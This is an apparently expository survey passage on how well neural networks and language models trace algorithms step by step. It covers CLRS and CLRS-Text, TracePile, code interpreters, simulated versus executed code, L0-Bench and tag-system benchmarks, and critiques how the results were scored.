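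The standard test trains a network on inputs of size 16 and tests it at size 64, or four times as large. One of the first networks scored above 90% on nearly all the tasks at size 16 but averaged only 45% at size 64. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, then improved the results considerably. They made the network work from its own predicted hints throughout training, where earlier networks had often received the correct ones. They also varied the training sizes up to 16, and added a way to compute with three points at a time, which suits the detours in Floyd–Warshall. The table shows the scores at size 64:

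| Family | Number of algorithms | Best first network on average (Veličković and colleagues) | Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 4 | 15.5% | 60.4% |
| Searching | 3 | 56.1% | 58.6% |
| Divide and conquer | 1 | 65.2% | 76.4% |
| Greedy | 2 | 75.8% | 91.2% |
| Dynamic programming | 3 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Graphs | 12 | 60.3% | 81.4% |
| Strings | 2 | 2.0% | 49.1% |
| Geometry | 3 | 61.2% | 94.1% |
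| Average of the eight families | | 50.8% | 74.1% |

These scores give partial credit for each correct part of an output. The last column shows results from networks trained on one task each, but Ibarz and colleagues also trained a single network on all thirty tasks and found that it matched the single-task networks on average.

Graph methods have improved considerably since then. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a network that keeps numbers for every pair of points. A single version trained on all thirty tasks, at sizes up to 16, averages 97.2% at size 64. It learned from the answers alone, without hints. A stricter version, for tasks that depend only on comparing numbers, gets depth-first search exactly right on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 points. The computation in each round grows with the cube of the number of points.

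### Turning a graph trace into text

Markeeva and colleagues built *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* directly on the older data. Each sample begins with the name of an algorithm, its input and the starting value of the trace. The model has to write the later states, a vertical bar, and the answer.

One of their samples runs Bellman–Ford, which finds the shortest routes from one point to all the others. It uses five points, numbered 0 to 4, with these links:

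| Link | 0–1 | 0–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The trace records, for each point, the point that comes just before it on the best route found so far. At the start every point refers to itself:

| Part of the sample | Text |
|---|---|
| Starting value | [0 1 2 3 4] |
| Trace | [0 0 0 3 4] |
| Answer | [0 0 0 1 2] |

After one round, the algorithm has found that points 1 and 2 are best reached from point 0. In the next round, it reaches point 3 through point 1, with a total length of 1 + 2 = 3, which is shorter than the 2 + 2 = 4 through point 2. It reaches point 4 through point 2, with a total length of 5.

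None of these lengths appears in the trace, because Markeeva and colleagues print only the variable that becomes the answer, here the list of preceding points. To choose between 3 and 4, the model has to work out both totals without writing them down. This is easy with two links, but on a longer route the model has to follow the points back to the start and add up all the lengths again. Their sample for finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that needs the fewest scalar multiplications likewise records the chosen splits but omits the multiplication counts that decide between them.

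Text serves as working memory only for the values the model writes down, so this format loses part of the benefit of a trace. Earlier experiments by Jojic and colleagues suggested the same, since the better of their bubble sort prompts was the one with the fuller state. Markeeva and colleagues let users change which variables the benchmark prints, though. One of the thirty tasks, checking whether two line segments cross, has no trace because it takes a small, fixed number of operations.

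A generator produces new test inputs for every evaluation. Markeeva and colleagues chose this approach because other researchers had found that scores on fixed tests can drop sharply when the numbers in familiar questions are changed.

### Gemma 2B on all thirty tasks

The main experiment trained Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on all thirty tasks at once. The training set had 10,000 prompts for each input size. The sizes differed between algorithms because some traces are much longer than others and Gemma could take in only 8,192 tokens. Insertion sort had ten sizes between 4 and 31. Bubble sort, heapsort and quicksort had only sizes 4, 5 and 10, and the search for bridges (links whose removal would split a graph) had only 4 and 5.

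A second version of the model used randomized position codes. A transformer needs a code that marks each token's position in the text, and a model trained only on short inputs gets no training on the codes for later positions. Randomized coding numbers the tokens of each training text with increasing numbers drawn at random from a wide range, here up to 10,000. A short text might then have tokens numbered 17, 402 and 3,911, so the model trains on high numbers before it has to process long texts.

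Markeeva and colleagues tested both versions at every size that fitted, up to 64, on five fresh sets of 125 samples per size. Both did well near the sizes they had trained on. Randomized codes improved the results at other sizes, but the benefit faded quickly beyond the largest training size. The researchers concluded that language models "barely extrapolate at all" on the benchmark. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose model from 2024, with two worked examples and no training on the benchmark. It did worse than Gemma on every algorithm.

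The comparison with Gemini is weak evidence about Gemini's ability to follow an algorithm. The benchmark has its own conventions, such as printing only one variable and merging many small steps into one line. The samples name the algorithm but contain no instructions, so Gemini had to infer these conventions from two examples, whereas Gemma had seen the conventions many thousands of times.

The score depended only on an exact match of the final array, so the models could write any trace before the bar. Markeeva and colleagues allowed this because they define reasoning as a robust procedure for solving a problem and don't require a model to write that procedure out. The experiment is a sound test of answers on new sizes, but it can't show whether Gemma's traces were faithful at the sizes where its answers were right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* examined that question for insertion sort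 two years later.

### How far behind graph networks is it?

Markeeva and colleagues overstate what graph networks could do at the time. Citing Ibarz and colleagues, they contrast Gemma's results with graph networks, which they say "easily" handle inputs four times their training size. Only 11 of the 30 specialist networks scored above 90% at size 64, and the average score on string algorithms was below 50%.

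The graph networks got partial credit for each correct entry, while the language models were scored by exact match. Suppose a model must output 64 entries and gets each one right with probability 0.97, independently of the others. Its partial-credit score is 97%, but it gets the whole array right with probability 0.97⁶⁴, or about 14%. A language model could therefore score very low while getting about as many entries right as a good graph network. The sorting task also differed, because a graph network only has to point from each number to the one before it, whereas Gemma had to write all the numbers out again. Veličković and colleagues also used the length of the true run to set how many rounds their networks performed, even in the test.

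Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, avoided exact match for this reason. They trained a much smaller transformer, with 70 million parameters, on CLRS-Text inputs of sizes 4 to 8 and 12, and tested it at sizes 10, 12 and 14. They scored separately whether the output had the right number of elements, whether it was free of stray characters, and what share of its elements were correct. At sizes it hadn't been trained on, the transformer often produced the wrong number of elements. If it is given 14 numbers to sort and returns only 12, it scores zero, however well those 12 are sorted. Some of the failure to extrapolate therefore comes from not having learned that a longer input needs a longer output, which has little to do with the algorithm.

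Bounsi and colleagues connected the transformer to a trained graph network so that it could read the network's internal numbers while producing text. Accuracy on problem sizes not seen in training rose by more than 20 percentage points in several algorithm families, which shows that the graph network's numbers held information the transformer lacked. But the combined system also needs the problem in graph form, so it can't answer a question given only as text.

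Markeeva and colleagues suspect that the cause is generating text one token at a time, since a graph network can settle many parts of an answer at once. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation. Other work confirms that the problem with length extends beyond their benchmark. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained Google's LaMDA models on strings of 10 to 21 bits to tell whether the number of ones was even. Increasing model size from 244 million to 64 billion parameters made little difference on longer strings. Training models to write out the steps first didn't solve the problem on their tasks either.

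*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, which trained models to evaluate nested expressions on runs of up to 595 tokens. Models that wrote one continuous chain of thought were nearly perfect within that range, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer runs. A recursive model, which handles each subproblem in a separate stretch of text, stayed accurate on most of the longer runs. It became less accurate only at the greatest lengths, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. This suggests that a model can handle a long run if no single subproblem is longer than those it was trained on.

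### TracePile

The unscored traces in CLRS-Text were later useful for checking training data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the benchmark's generator to help build TracePile, a collection of 2.6 million worked program runs. About 949,000 of them come from classical algorithms and the rest from programming contests and mathematics.

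Raw traces such as [0 0 0 3 4] don't resemble ordinary explanations, so Chen and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, describe each run in words. For the algorithmic tasks, the model also had to list the intermediate states and the answer in a fixed format. A program compared this list with the true run, and they discarded any sample that didn't match. They had the model attempt each problem five times, to get more correct descriptions of the hard ones, and discarded everything above 8,000 tokens. The program checked only the list, so an error elsewhere in the description could still get through.

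They then trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters on TracePile, followed by general instruction data. The comparison models received only the instruction data. On the CLRS tasks the results were:

| Model | Without TracePile | With TracePile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 25.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 42.2% | 49.4% |

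All four models gained between seven and nine points, but even the best stayed below 50% on algorithms in its training data. Scores also rose on some other tasks. For example, a Qwen-2.5 model went from 68.4% to 87.6% on puzzles about who holds which object after a series of swaps, which need the same kind of bookkeeping as a trace. But both Llama models lost about five points on GraphWiz, another set of graph problems.

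Part of the improvement could come from more training. Chen and colleagues addressed this by removing one type of training data at a time for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the classical algorithms, the model's average on the three algorithmic tests fell from 40.3% to 33.2%, while leaving out the mathematics barely changed the average. This is fairly good evidence that the worked runs of algorithms produced much of the gain on those tests. The results provide little evidence about long runs, because the 8,000-token limit had removed them.

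### GPT-4 with a code interpreter

Other researchers let the model write and run a program instead of trying to teach it to carry out the algorithm in text. In *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*, McLeish, Schwarzschild and Goldstein (2024) gave the thirty CLRS tasks to a November 2023 preview version of GPT-4 with a Python interpreter. Their prompts named or briefly described the algorithm, gave the data, and asked for as much work as possible, "at least the first step". Tested on ten large problems per task, GPT-4 beat the best published graph networks on 24 of the 30 tasks.

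Quicksort picks one number, moves the smaller numbers to its left and the larger ones to its right, and then sorts each side the same way. In a transcript of GPT-4 sorting a list of 16 numbers, the model traced the first of these divisions in words. It then said it would do the rest in Python, and the interpreter completed the sort correctly.

Many of GPT-4's failures had little to do with calculation mistakes. On a scheduling task, it often used a different method from the one named in the prompt and got an answer that the benchmark counted as wrong. Breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level, can visit the points in several correct orders, but the benchmark accepts only the order that breaks ties in favor of lower-numbered points. When McLeish and colleagues added this rule to the prompt, GPT-4 sometimes also applied it to other parts of the algorithm. Some runs failed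 because the test version of OpenAI's interface couldn't run the code or find a file. The main comparison with graph networks leaves out system errors and replies in which GPT-4 asked a question.

Two open models without an interpreter, Llama-2-70B and Zephyr-7B, did much worse, even on the smaller problems. They sometimes described and carried out an algorithm incorrectly but still gave the right answer. McLeish and colleagues think the missing interpreter probably explains their frequent errors on long runs. That is plausible, but the open models were also weaker than GPT-4 in general, so measuring the interpreter's effect would require testing the same model with and without it.

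### Words, simulated code and executed code

Even that comparison changes two things at once. A model that uses an interpreter has to express its method as a program, and it also hands the execution to a machine. Writing code might help by itself, because a program forces the model to be exact about loops and conditions. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by adding a third condition:

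- In the words condition, the model reasons in ordinary language and may not write code.
- In the simulation condition, it writes a Python program, works through it in text, and gives the result.
- In the execution condition, Python runs the program from the simulation condition.

If code helps because it is exact, simulation should beat words. If it helps because a machine runs it, only execution should do better.

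The experiment used 40 tasks from CLRS, a set of NP-hard problems and a custom collection that includes arithmetic. There were 1,113 problems. Six models attempted each one three times in each condition, which gave 20,034 comparisons:

| Model | Words | Simulation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 23.6% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.7% | 20.5% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 18.1% | 51.8% |
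| Codestral-2508 | 15.0% | 15.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.1% | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 12.7% | 13.2% | 42.1% |
| All six | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |

Simulation and words differed by 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. Execution beat simulation by 31.5 points, with an interval from 29.2 to 33.7. The pattern was the same in all six models, and execution stayed well ahead as the problems got harder.

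Tong and colleagues then broke the second gap into two parts. Let C be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the chance that the model's simulation is wrong although the program is right, and r the chance that the simulation is right although the program fails. Then

advantage of execution = P(C) · e − P(not C) · r.

The first term counts the cases where the program was correct but the model simulated it incorrectly, which made up 33.08% of all comparisons. The second counts the cases where the program failed but the model still gave the right answer, which made up 1.61%. The difference is the 31.47 percentage points in the results.

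The simulation was also unreliable. Programs were right in 48.84% of cases, but in 33.08% of all cases the model had a correct program and still got the wrong answer when it tried to work through it. It therefore failed on about two-thirds of the correct programs. When the program was wrong, the model found the right answer only about 3% of the time. Some of these cases may not be corrections, since a model can ignore its program and answer the question directly.

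This is strong evidence that carrying out the steps was the main obstacle for these models. Ordinary reasoning in words had no advantage here, although GPT-4 did far better from English steps than from Python in the earlier result. The difference may be that Zheng and colleagues supplied carefully written steps with reminders to record each value, whereas these models had to come up with the method themselves.

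### The argument that words add nothing

Tong and colleagues go further, arguing that reasoning in words contains no useful information beyond what is in the code. Their first argument is a mathematical model that represents a written solution by two lists of numbers, a core B that determines the answer and surface features U, such as names and phrasing. The answer is Y = θ·B + ε, where θ is a fixed set of weights and ε is noise. In this model, words have the surface features of code plus extra variation, because a method can be described in many more ways in English than in code.

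Now take any predictor of the form a·B + v·U. Its average squared error is

error from the core + vᵀΣv,

where Σ measures how much the surface features vary. The first part is the same for code and words. The second is at least as large for words because they vary more, so in this model code can never be worse.

The proof assumes that the extra variation is noise unrelated to the answer, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. The assumption fails if a description in words includes something useful that the program leaves out, such as the value of a variable after each step. Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer the model mainly as a way to build intuition.

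Their second argument is an experiment in which models translated their own programs into words. A model then received either the question alone, the question with its original reasoning in words, or the question with the translation. If the program had lost something important, the translation should help less. The difference between translated and original reasoning was not statistically significant, but the more detailed results for Claude Haiku 4.5 favour the original in every test. With five examples to guide the translator, accuracy was 32.7% for the question alone, 50.0% with the translation and 55.7% with the original reasoning. With no examples, the translation reached only 42.4%. The gap depends on how well the model translates, so it doesn't prove that words contain more than programs, but the lack of a significant difference in the main test doesn't show that the two are equal.

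### Which tasks produce the gap

The advantage of execution is very uneven across the 40 tasks. Tong and colleagues grouped them by how the number of steps grows with the input size n:

| Growth in steps | Tasks | Problems | Words | Simulation | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (arithmetic) | 3 | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| log n | 1 | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| n | 4 | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
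| n² | 16 | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| n log n, n² log n or n³ | 10 | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NP-hard | 6 | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |

Ten tasks, including sorting, scheduling and convex hulls, have a score of zero in every condition, even execution. Six models from 2024 and 2025 are unlikely to have failed to write a single working program for any of these problems, since GPT-4 had already sorted lists with an interpreter. The zeros more likely come from how the tasks state or check the required output. They don't create the gap between the conditions, but they lower all the averages, so 17% is a poor estimate of how well the models can follow a textbook algorithm.

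The six NP-hard tasks account for more than half of the advantage of execution. CLRS excludes such problems. Python also had access to PuLP, an optimization library, and to several other scientific libraries. A program can solve a whole problem with one line that calls such a library, but a model simulating that line has no steps to follow. Some simulations of these tasks may therefore have failed because the model couldn't reproduce a solver's result, which is harder than tracing bubble sort. The results for the group that grows as n², which includes many of the CLRS algorithms, better reflect how well models trace algorithms. Execution still beat simulation by 28 points in that group.

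Tong and colleagues scored only final answers, so their results don't show where a simulation went wrong or whether the model followed its own program. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi puzzle also involved the question of whether a working program should count as success.

GPT-5.4's results suggest that a stronger model loses much less by working through a program itself instead of running it. On a subset of 350 problems, it scored 42.6% with words, 41.4% with simulation and 54.0% with execution, a gap of about 13 points between simulation and execution. Claude Opus 4.6's results are too incomplete to rank the three methods. It scored 52.7% with words, 73.4% with simulation and 77.5% with execution, but these scores are based on 330, 158 and 138 answers respectively. If all the missing answers counted as wrong, the scores would be 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, and words would rank first instead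 of last.

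## Tracing programs the model has never seen

Nearly all the experiments so far use standard textbook algorithms. A model trained on thousands of explanations of bubble sort has learned that the result is a sorted list, and it may also have learned how a typical run goes. A right answer can therefore come from recall, where the model produces what usually follows in familiar code, or from execution, where it works out each step from the instructions and the current state. To tell the two apart, researchers change a familiar program slightly, generate new programs at random, or invent rules whose symbols mean nothing outside the test.

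### Small changes to familiar programs

In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) gave six models short Python programs and asked for the result of each, without an interpreter. The strongest models were the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and Meta's open model Llama-3-70B. The researchers scored only the final result.

The simplest programs are straight-line programs, which are lists of instructions such as "a1 += a2" (add a2 to a1) with no loops or branches. The researchers randomly generated programs of 10 to 50 instructions and asked for the final value of one variable. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were reliable, while older models such as Llama-2-70B failed even on short programs. Most errors occurred when a model wrote only the result and no trace. The models could not have recalled the results of random programs, so this is fairly good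 evidence that the two best models could execute simple instructions.

The models still made mistakes. In one program, the last instruction that changes a4 sets it to the value of a3, which is 20 at that point. GPT-4 found the right instruction but kept applying later changes to a3 and gave the result, 22, as the value of a4.

Loops leave more room for shortcuts. If a program starts at −2 and adds 2 ten times, a model can correctly compute −2 + 2 × 10 = 18 without tracing the ten steps. On programs with nested loops, accuracy dropped most sharply beyond two levels of nesting. With three levels, if each loop runs five times, the innermost line runs 125 times. GPT-4 beat Llama-3-70B on these programs while writing less text, and La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the logs that GPT-4 was recognizing patterns and guessing the result.

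Errors in such shortcuts can go unnoticed. One transcript, printed as an example of a correct simulation, covers five separate loops in one line each. For the last loop, the model writes that a variable starts at 1 and will be multiplied by −2 ten times. It gives the result as −1024, but the right answer is 1024.

The researchers also tried redundancy by giving a model several differently written programs and telling it that all of them return the same result, so it could check one run against another. This didn't help GPT-4, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse than with a single program.

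The sorting test used eight algorithms, each in an iterative version (using loops) and a recursive version (using a function that calls itself). The lists had 10 to 40 numbers. If a model executes the code, its score should fall with longer lists and slower algorithms, but La Malfa and colleagues found that scores were only weakly related to either. Models did better on well-known algorithms such as insertion sort and quicksort than on less common ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo was accurate on lists of 40 numbers, although it wrote much less for them than for shorter lists. It had apparently stopped simulating the algorithm and just written out the sorted list, which the researchers call "lazy execution", while GPT-4 continued to simulate the steps.

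Another clue is that the model lost a number when sorting a list of 30. The original list contains 58 four times, but the sorted list contains it only three times. Bubble sort only swaps numbers, so it can't lose one. The researchers suspect that the model left out the fourth 58 because it assigned a low probability to another repeat. But a copying error between steps could also explain the missing number, so it doesn't prove that the model skipped the algorithm.

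The comparison between sorting methods is flawed because the printed code for the recursive "insertion sort" is identical to the code for the recursive selection sort. Unless this is a printing error, any difference between their two scores is not due to the algorithm.

La Malfa and colleagues tested recall more directly by pairing five familiar programs with altered versions of about the same length. They hid the function names, so a model had to recognize the program from its code. Four of the pairs behave like this:

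| Familiar program | Result | Altered program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci number for n = 10 | 55 | Padovan number for n = 10 | 12 |
| Bubble sort of [3 1 2] | [1 2 3] | Descending bubble sort of [3 1 2] | [3 2 1] |
| Sum of the whole numbers below 10 | 45 | Same numbers, but subtracting the odd ones | −5 |
| Is 10 a prime number? | No | Is the number after 10 prime? | Yes |

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were all accurate on familiar programs and significantly worse on altered versions of them. For example, a program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, was altered to produce the Padovan sequence, in which each number is the sum of the numbers two and three places back. Telling the models to simulate every instruction and report the trace after each loop iteration improved the results only slightly.

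This suggests that recall helped with the familiar programs, but the altered ones are also somewhat harder to execute. The Padovan program has four changing values instead of three, and the altered sum involves negative numbers. Counting how often a model's wrong answer matched the familiar program's answer would help separate the two explanations.

A variant in the appendix may be a clearer case of recall. It is another descending bubble sort, which sets the left number of each pair to the larger of the two and then sets the right number to the smaller. But the first instruction overwrites the left number before the second one runs. Given [1 2], the program changes the left number to 2, takes the smaller of 2 and 2, and returns [2 2]. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 scored zero on this program. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the failure to the more convoluted swap. The models may also have returned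 a properly sorted list, which the code seems meant to produce but doesn't.

Recall can also affect tests written in ordinary language. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, pairing programs with equivalent word problems, such as ones about people exchanging goods. Scores on the two forms correlated on most tasks. But when they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct the opening of some items from a published test on tracking objects, it continued the text almost word for word. Scores on that test may therefore partly measure memory.

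### Random programs in L0-Bench

In their benchmark, L0-Bench, Sun and colleagues generate both the programs and their inputs. They build random Python functions from a few kinds of line, following a set of rules called a grammar. A function may assign a value, add an item to a list, remove a list's last item, and contain "if" blocks and "while" loops. The only operations are addition, subtraction and checking whether two values are equal or different.

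Many of these limits exist because models made mistakes without them. Sun and colleagues left out multiplication, remainders and "less than" because many models couldn't do them reliably. Their programs also compute every condition on its own line, because in early trials some models misread conditions such as "if x != 0". The main test set has no nested loops. Each step is therefore about as easy as the researchers could make it, and the main difficulty is getting every step right. A generator like this can also supply training data, and *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025) trains small transformers on similar programs.

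Here is a short program that follows these rules:

```
L1  def function(x, lst_y):
L2      lst_y.pop()
L3      c = 0
L4      cond_c = c != 2
L5      while cond_c:
L6          lst_y.append(x)
L7          c = c + 1
L8          cond_c = c != 2
L9      return
```

It removes the last item of a list and then adds the number x twice. With x = 4 and the list [7,1,5,2,8], the trace has 13 steps:

```
L2,lst_y:[7,1,5,2]
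L3,c:0
L4,cond_c:True
L5,
L6,lst_y:[7,1,5,2,4]
L7,c:1
L8,cond_c:True
L5,
L6,lst_y:[7,1,5,2,4,4]
L7,c:2
L8,cond_c:False
L5,
L9,
```

Line 5 changes no variable, so its steps show only the line number. It appears three times because Python checks the condition before each pass through the loop and once more before leaving it.

The prompt contains the program, a new input and four demonstrations, each a complete, correct trace of the same program on a different input. The 2,000 test problems are in four equal groups, with traces that average 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. No program has more than 50 lines, so the long traces come from loops that repeat the same lines many times.

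### Scores on short and long traces

Sun and colleagues tested models available in early 2025. The table shows whole-trace accuracy for a single attempt:

| Model | 13 steps | 80 steps | 164 steps | 246 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 98.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 87.8% | 95.1% |
| o1 | 96.6% | 97.4% | 91.4% | 82.6% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
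| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 76.4% | 74.2% | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.2% | 61.7% | 59.2% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| o3-mini | 98.8% | 67.2% | 46.2% | 30.0% | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8% | 9.6% | 8.6% | 6.3% | 11.3% |

GPT-4o averaged 112.5 correct steps out of 125.8 before its first error, although almost a quarter of its traces failed. The average is high because it includes the perfect traces. If these count at full length, the failed traces had about 56 steps left on average when the first error occurred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed less often than o1 but averaged fewer correct steps before the first error, 118.6 against 122.2, so its few failures must have come much earlier.

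Most models did worse on longer traces, but the decline was much smaller than it would be if every step carried the same independent risk of error. GPT-4o got 85.8% of the 13-step traces right, which implies a success rate of about 98.8% per step. At that rate, it would complete only about 6% of the 246-step traces, but it completed 69%. The extra steps in a long trace are mostly further rounds of a loop, and the demonstrations already show many of these. Errors also tend to cluster in certain programs, which leaves the others with a much lower risk than the average.

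Some of the smaller reasoning models even scored lower on the shortest traces than on those of 80 steps. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, scored 45.3% on the shortest traces and 66.7% on the 80-step ones. A limit on output length probably contributed. Sun and colleagues stopped reasoning models at 20 times the length of the true trace. For the shortest traces, that limit is only two or three thousand tokens, and this model wrote about 2,600 tokens of reasoning on them.

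Newer models tested on existing software still did worse on longer runs. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026), the best setting correctly predicted 93.0% of outputs on shorter runs and 77.0% on longer ones.

Sun and colleagues found three common kinds of failure. Models repeated or dropped items when they copied a list. Small models sometimes got a comparison as simple as 10 == 10 wrong and then took the wrong branch. GPT-4o and o3-mini often skipped the last check of a loop condition, the third "L5," in the example above, although the demonstrations include this check.

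List length had a large effect in separate tests of single operations. In very short programs that only read entries from a list, GPT-4o averaged 5.2 correct steps out of 5.3 when the list had 5 to 10 items, but only 3.2 when it had 50 to 55. This supports Zheng and colleagues' decision to label every list entry in their prompts.

### Thinking, voting and more demonstrations

A long chain of thought before the trace helped considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 95.1% with it and 86.1% without it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, fell from 86.6% to 23.3% without it. In one of QwQ-32B's printed responses, the model goes through the program in words, misreads which lines belong to an "if" block, corrects itself, and checks everything again before writing the final trace.

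The large drop for QwQ-32B probably overstates the benefit of thinking. Sun and colleagues switched off its thinking by starting the answer for it, and there is little reason to expect the model to answer well that way. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 50.4%.

Voting also helped. Sun and colleagues ran each problem 31 times, each time with four demonstrations drawn from a pool of 64, and took the most common trace. Each problem has only one correct trace but many possible wrong ones, so the correct trace can win without a majority. For example, it wins with 9 votes if the other 22 runs all produce different wrong traces.

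| Model | Single attempt | Vote of 31 | At least one of 31 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.6% | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.4% | 54.7% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3% | 22.8% | 44.1% |

Voting fails when many runs make the same mistake, such as leaving out the same line, which limits the benefit of adding votes. Sun and colleagues tested two Qwen models with up to 1,024 runs but found little improvement beyond 32 to 64. Drawing different demonstrations for each run worked better than reordering the same four, perhaps because it made the runs less likely to share an error. The last column depends on knowing the right answer, so it shows what a perfect method of choosing could achieve. Other researchers vote on single steps instead of whole traces.

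More demonstrations had mixed effects on Llama-3.1-70B:

| Average trace length | 2 demonstrations | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 steps | 49.1% | 58.2% | 66.7% | 71.1% | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| 80 steps | 32.4% | 40.4% | 48.0% | 53.3% | 55.3% | 49.2% |
| 164 steps | 28.1% | 36.3% | 43.1% | 46.6% | 39.9% | 23.5% |
| 246 steps | 28.0% | 34.6% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 23.4% | 1.5% |

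With 64 demonstrations, the prompts for the two longest groups exceeded the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, so those two scores are weak evidence about the effect of demonstrations. But accuracy on the longest traces had already fallen to 23.4% with 32 demonstrations, when the prompt had about 100,000 tokens. The demonstrations were all relevant, since each traced the program being tested. The model was worse at using them in a very long prompt than its official limit suggests.

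L0-Bench's programs are random, so a model can't trace them by recalling a known algorithm. But it could still imitate the demonstrations, which are correct runs of the same program. Some programs visit the same lines in the same order on most inputs, so a model could copy the line numbers and work out only the new values. When Sun and colleagues used demonstrations from other programs instead, accuracy fell for both Qwen2.5-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they removed the program and left only the demonstrations, Qwen2.5-32B still produced some correct traces. The scores in the main table therefore measure how well a model traces a new program after seeing four correct runs of it, which is easier than tracing it from the code alone.

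### Rules made of arbitrary symbols

Turing Machine Bench, from *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025), uses tag systems instead of a programming language. A tag system is a very simple model of computation that the mathematician Emil Post described in 1943. It has a row of symbols, called the queue, and one rule for each symbol. At every step, the language model reads the first symbol, adds the symbols from its rule to the end of the queue, and deletes the first m symbols. The process stops when fewer than m symbols are left.

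The example in their prompt uses m = 2, the queue B C A, and three rules: A adds C A C, B adds A, and C adds B. The run takes four steps:

| Step | Symbol read | Symbols added | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A A |
| 2 | A | C A C | C A C |
| 3 | C | B | C B |
| 4 | C | B | B |

Tag systems with m = 2 can be designed to carry out any computation possible on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The benchmark is named after this result, but its rules are random. A good score shows that a model can apply a few unfamiliar rules exactly, but doesn't establish that it could run any algorithm.

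The main test has 100 systems with five symbols each. The starting queues have two to nine symbols, and each rule adds one to five symbols. The model must write the queue after every step, up to 30 steps, though eleven systems stop earlier.

Wu and colleagues use three scores. The pass rate is the same as whole-trace accuracy. For the other two, they calculate ACC(i), the share of queues that are right at step i, and average it over the T steps:

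SWA = Σ wᵢ · ACC(i) / Σ wᵢ, for i from 1 to T.

The weight wᵢ is either 1 for every step or equal to i, which makes later steps count more. Although ACC(i) is called "step accuracy", it compares each queue with the true run, so it marks a step as wrong when the model correctly applies a rule to a queue that already contains an error.

Some models took both this test and L0-Bench:

| Model | Turing Machine Bench, up to 30 steps | L0-Bench, 126 steps on average |
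|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | |
| Grok-3-Beta | 86% | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19% | 55.2% |
| o3-mini | 7% | 60.6% |

All the models scored on both benchmarks did worse on the tag systems than on L0-Bench, although the tag-system runs are much shorter. One likely reason is that the model has to copy out the whole queue at every step, and in one of the paper's examples the queue grows from 4 symbols to 20. With only five different symbols, long stretches look alike, which makes it easy to drop a symbol. The prompt also contains just one worked example, from a different system, whereas L0-Bench gives four traces of the same program the model has to trace.

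Skill at following rules doesn't easily explain the ranking. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, scored 82%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, scored 45%. Wu and colleagues limited each response to 16,384 tokens unless they stated otherwise, and some models filled their responses with repetition. Reasoning models may have run out of tokens before finishing the run, so the low scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini don't necessarily mean they applied the rules wrongly.

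Wu and colleagues ran the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten selected systems until it made a mistake, for up to 1,000 steps. The earliest mistake came at step 16 and the latest at step 683, a wide range which suggests that the particular system matters a great deal. They attribute the failures to the way language models generate text token by token, but the experiment doesn't test this cause.

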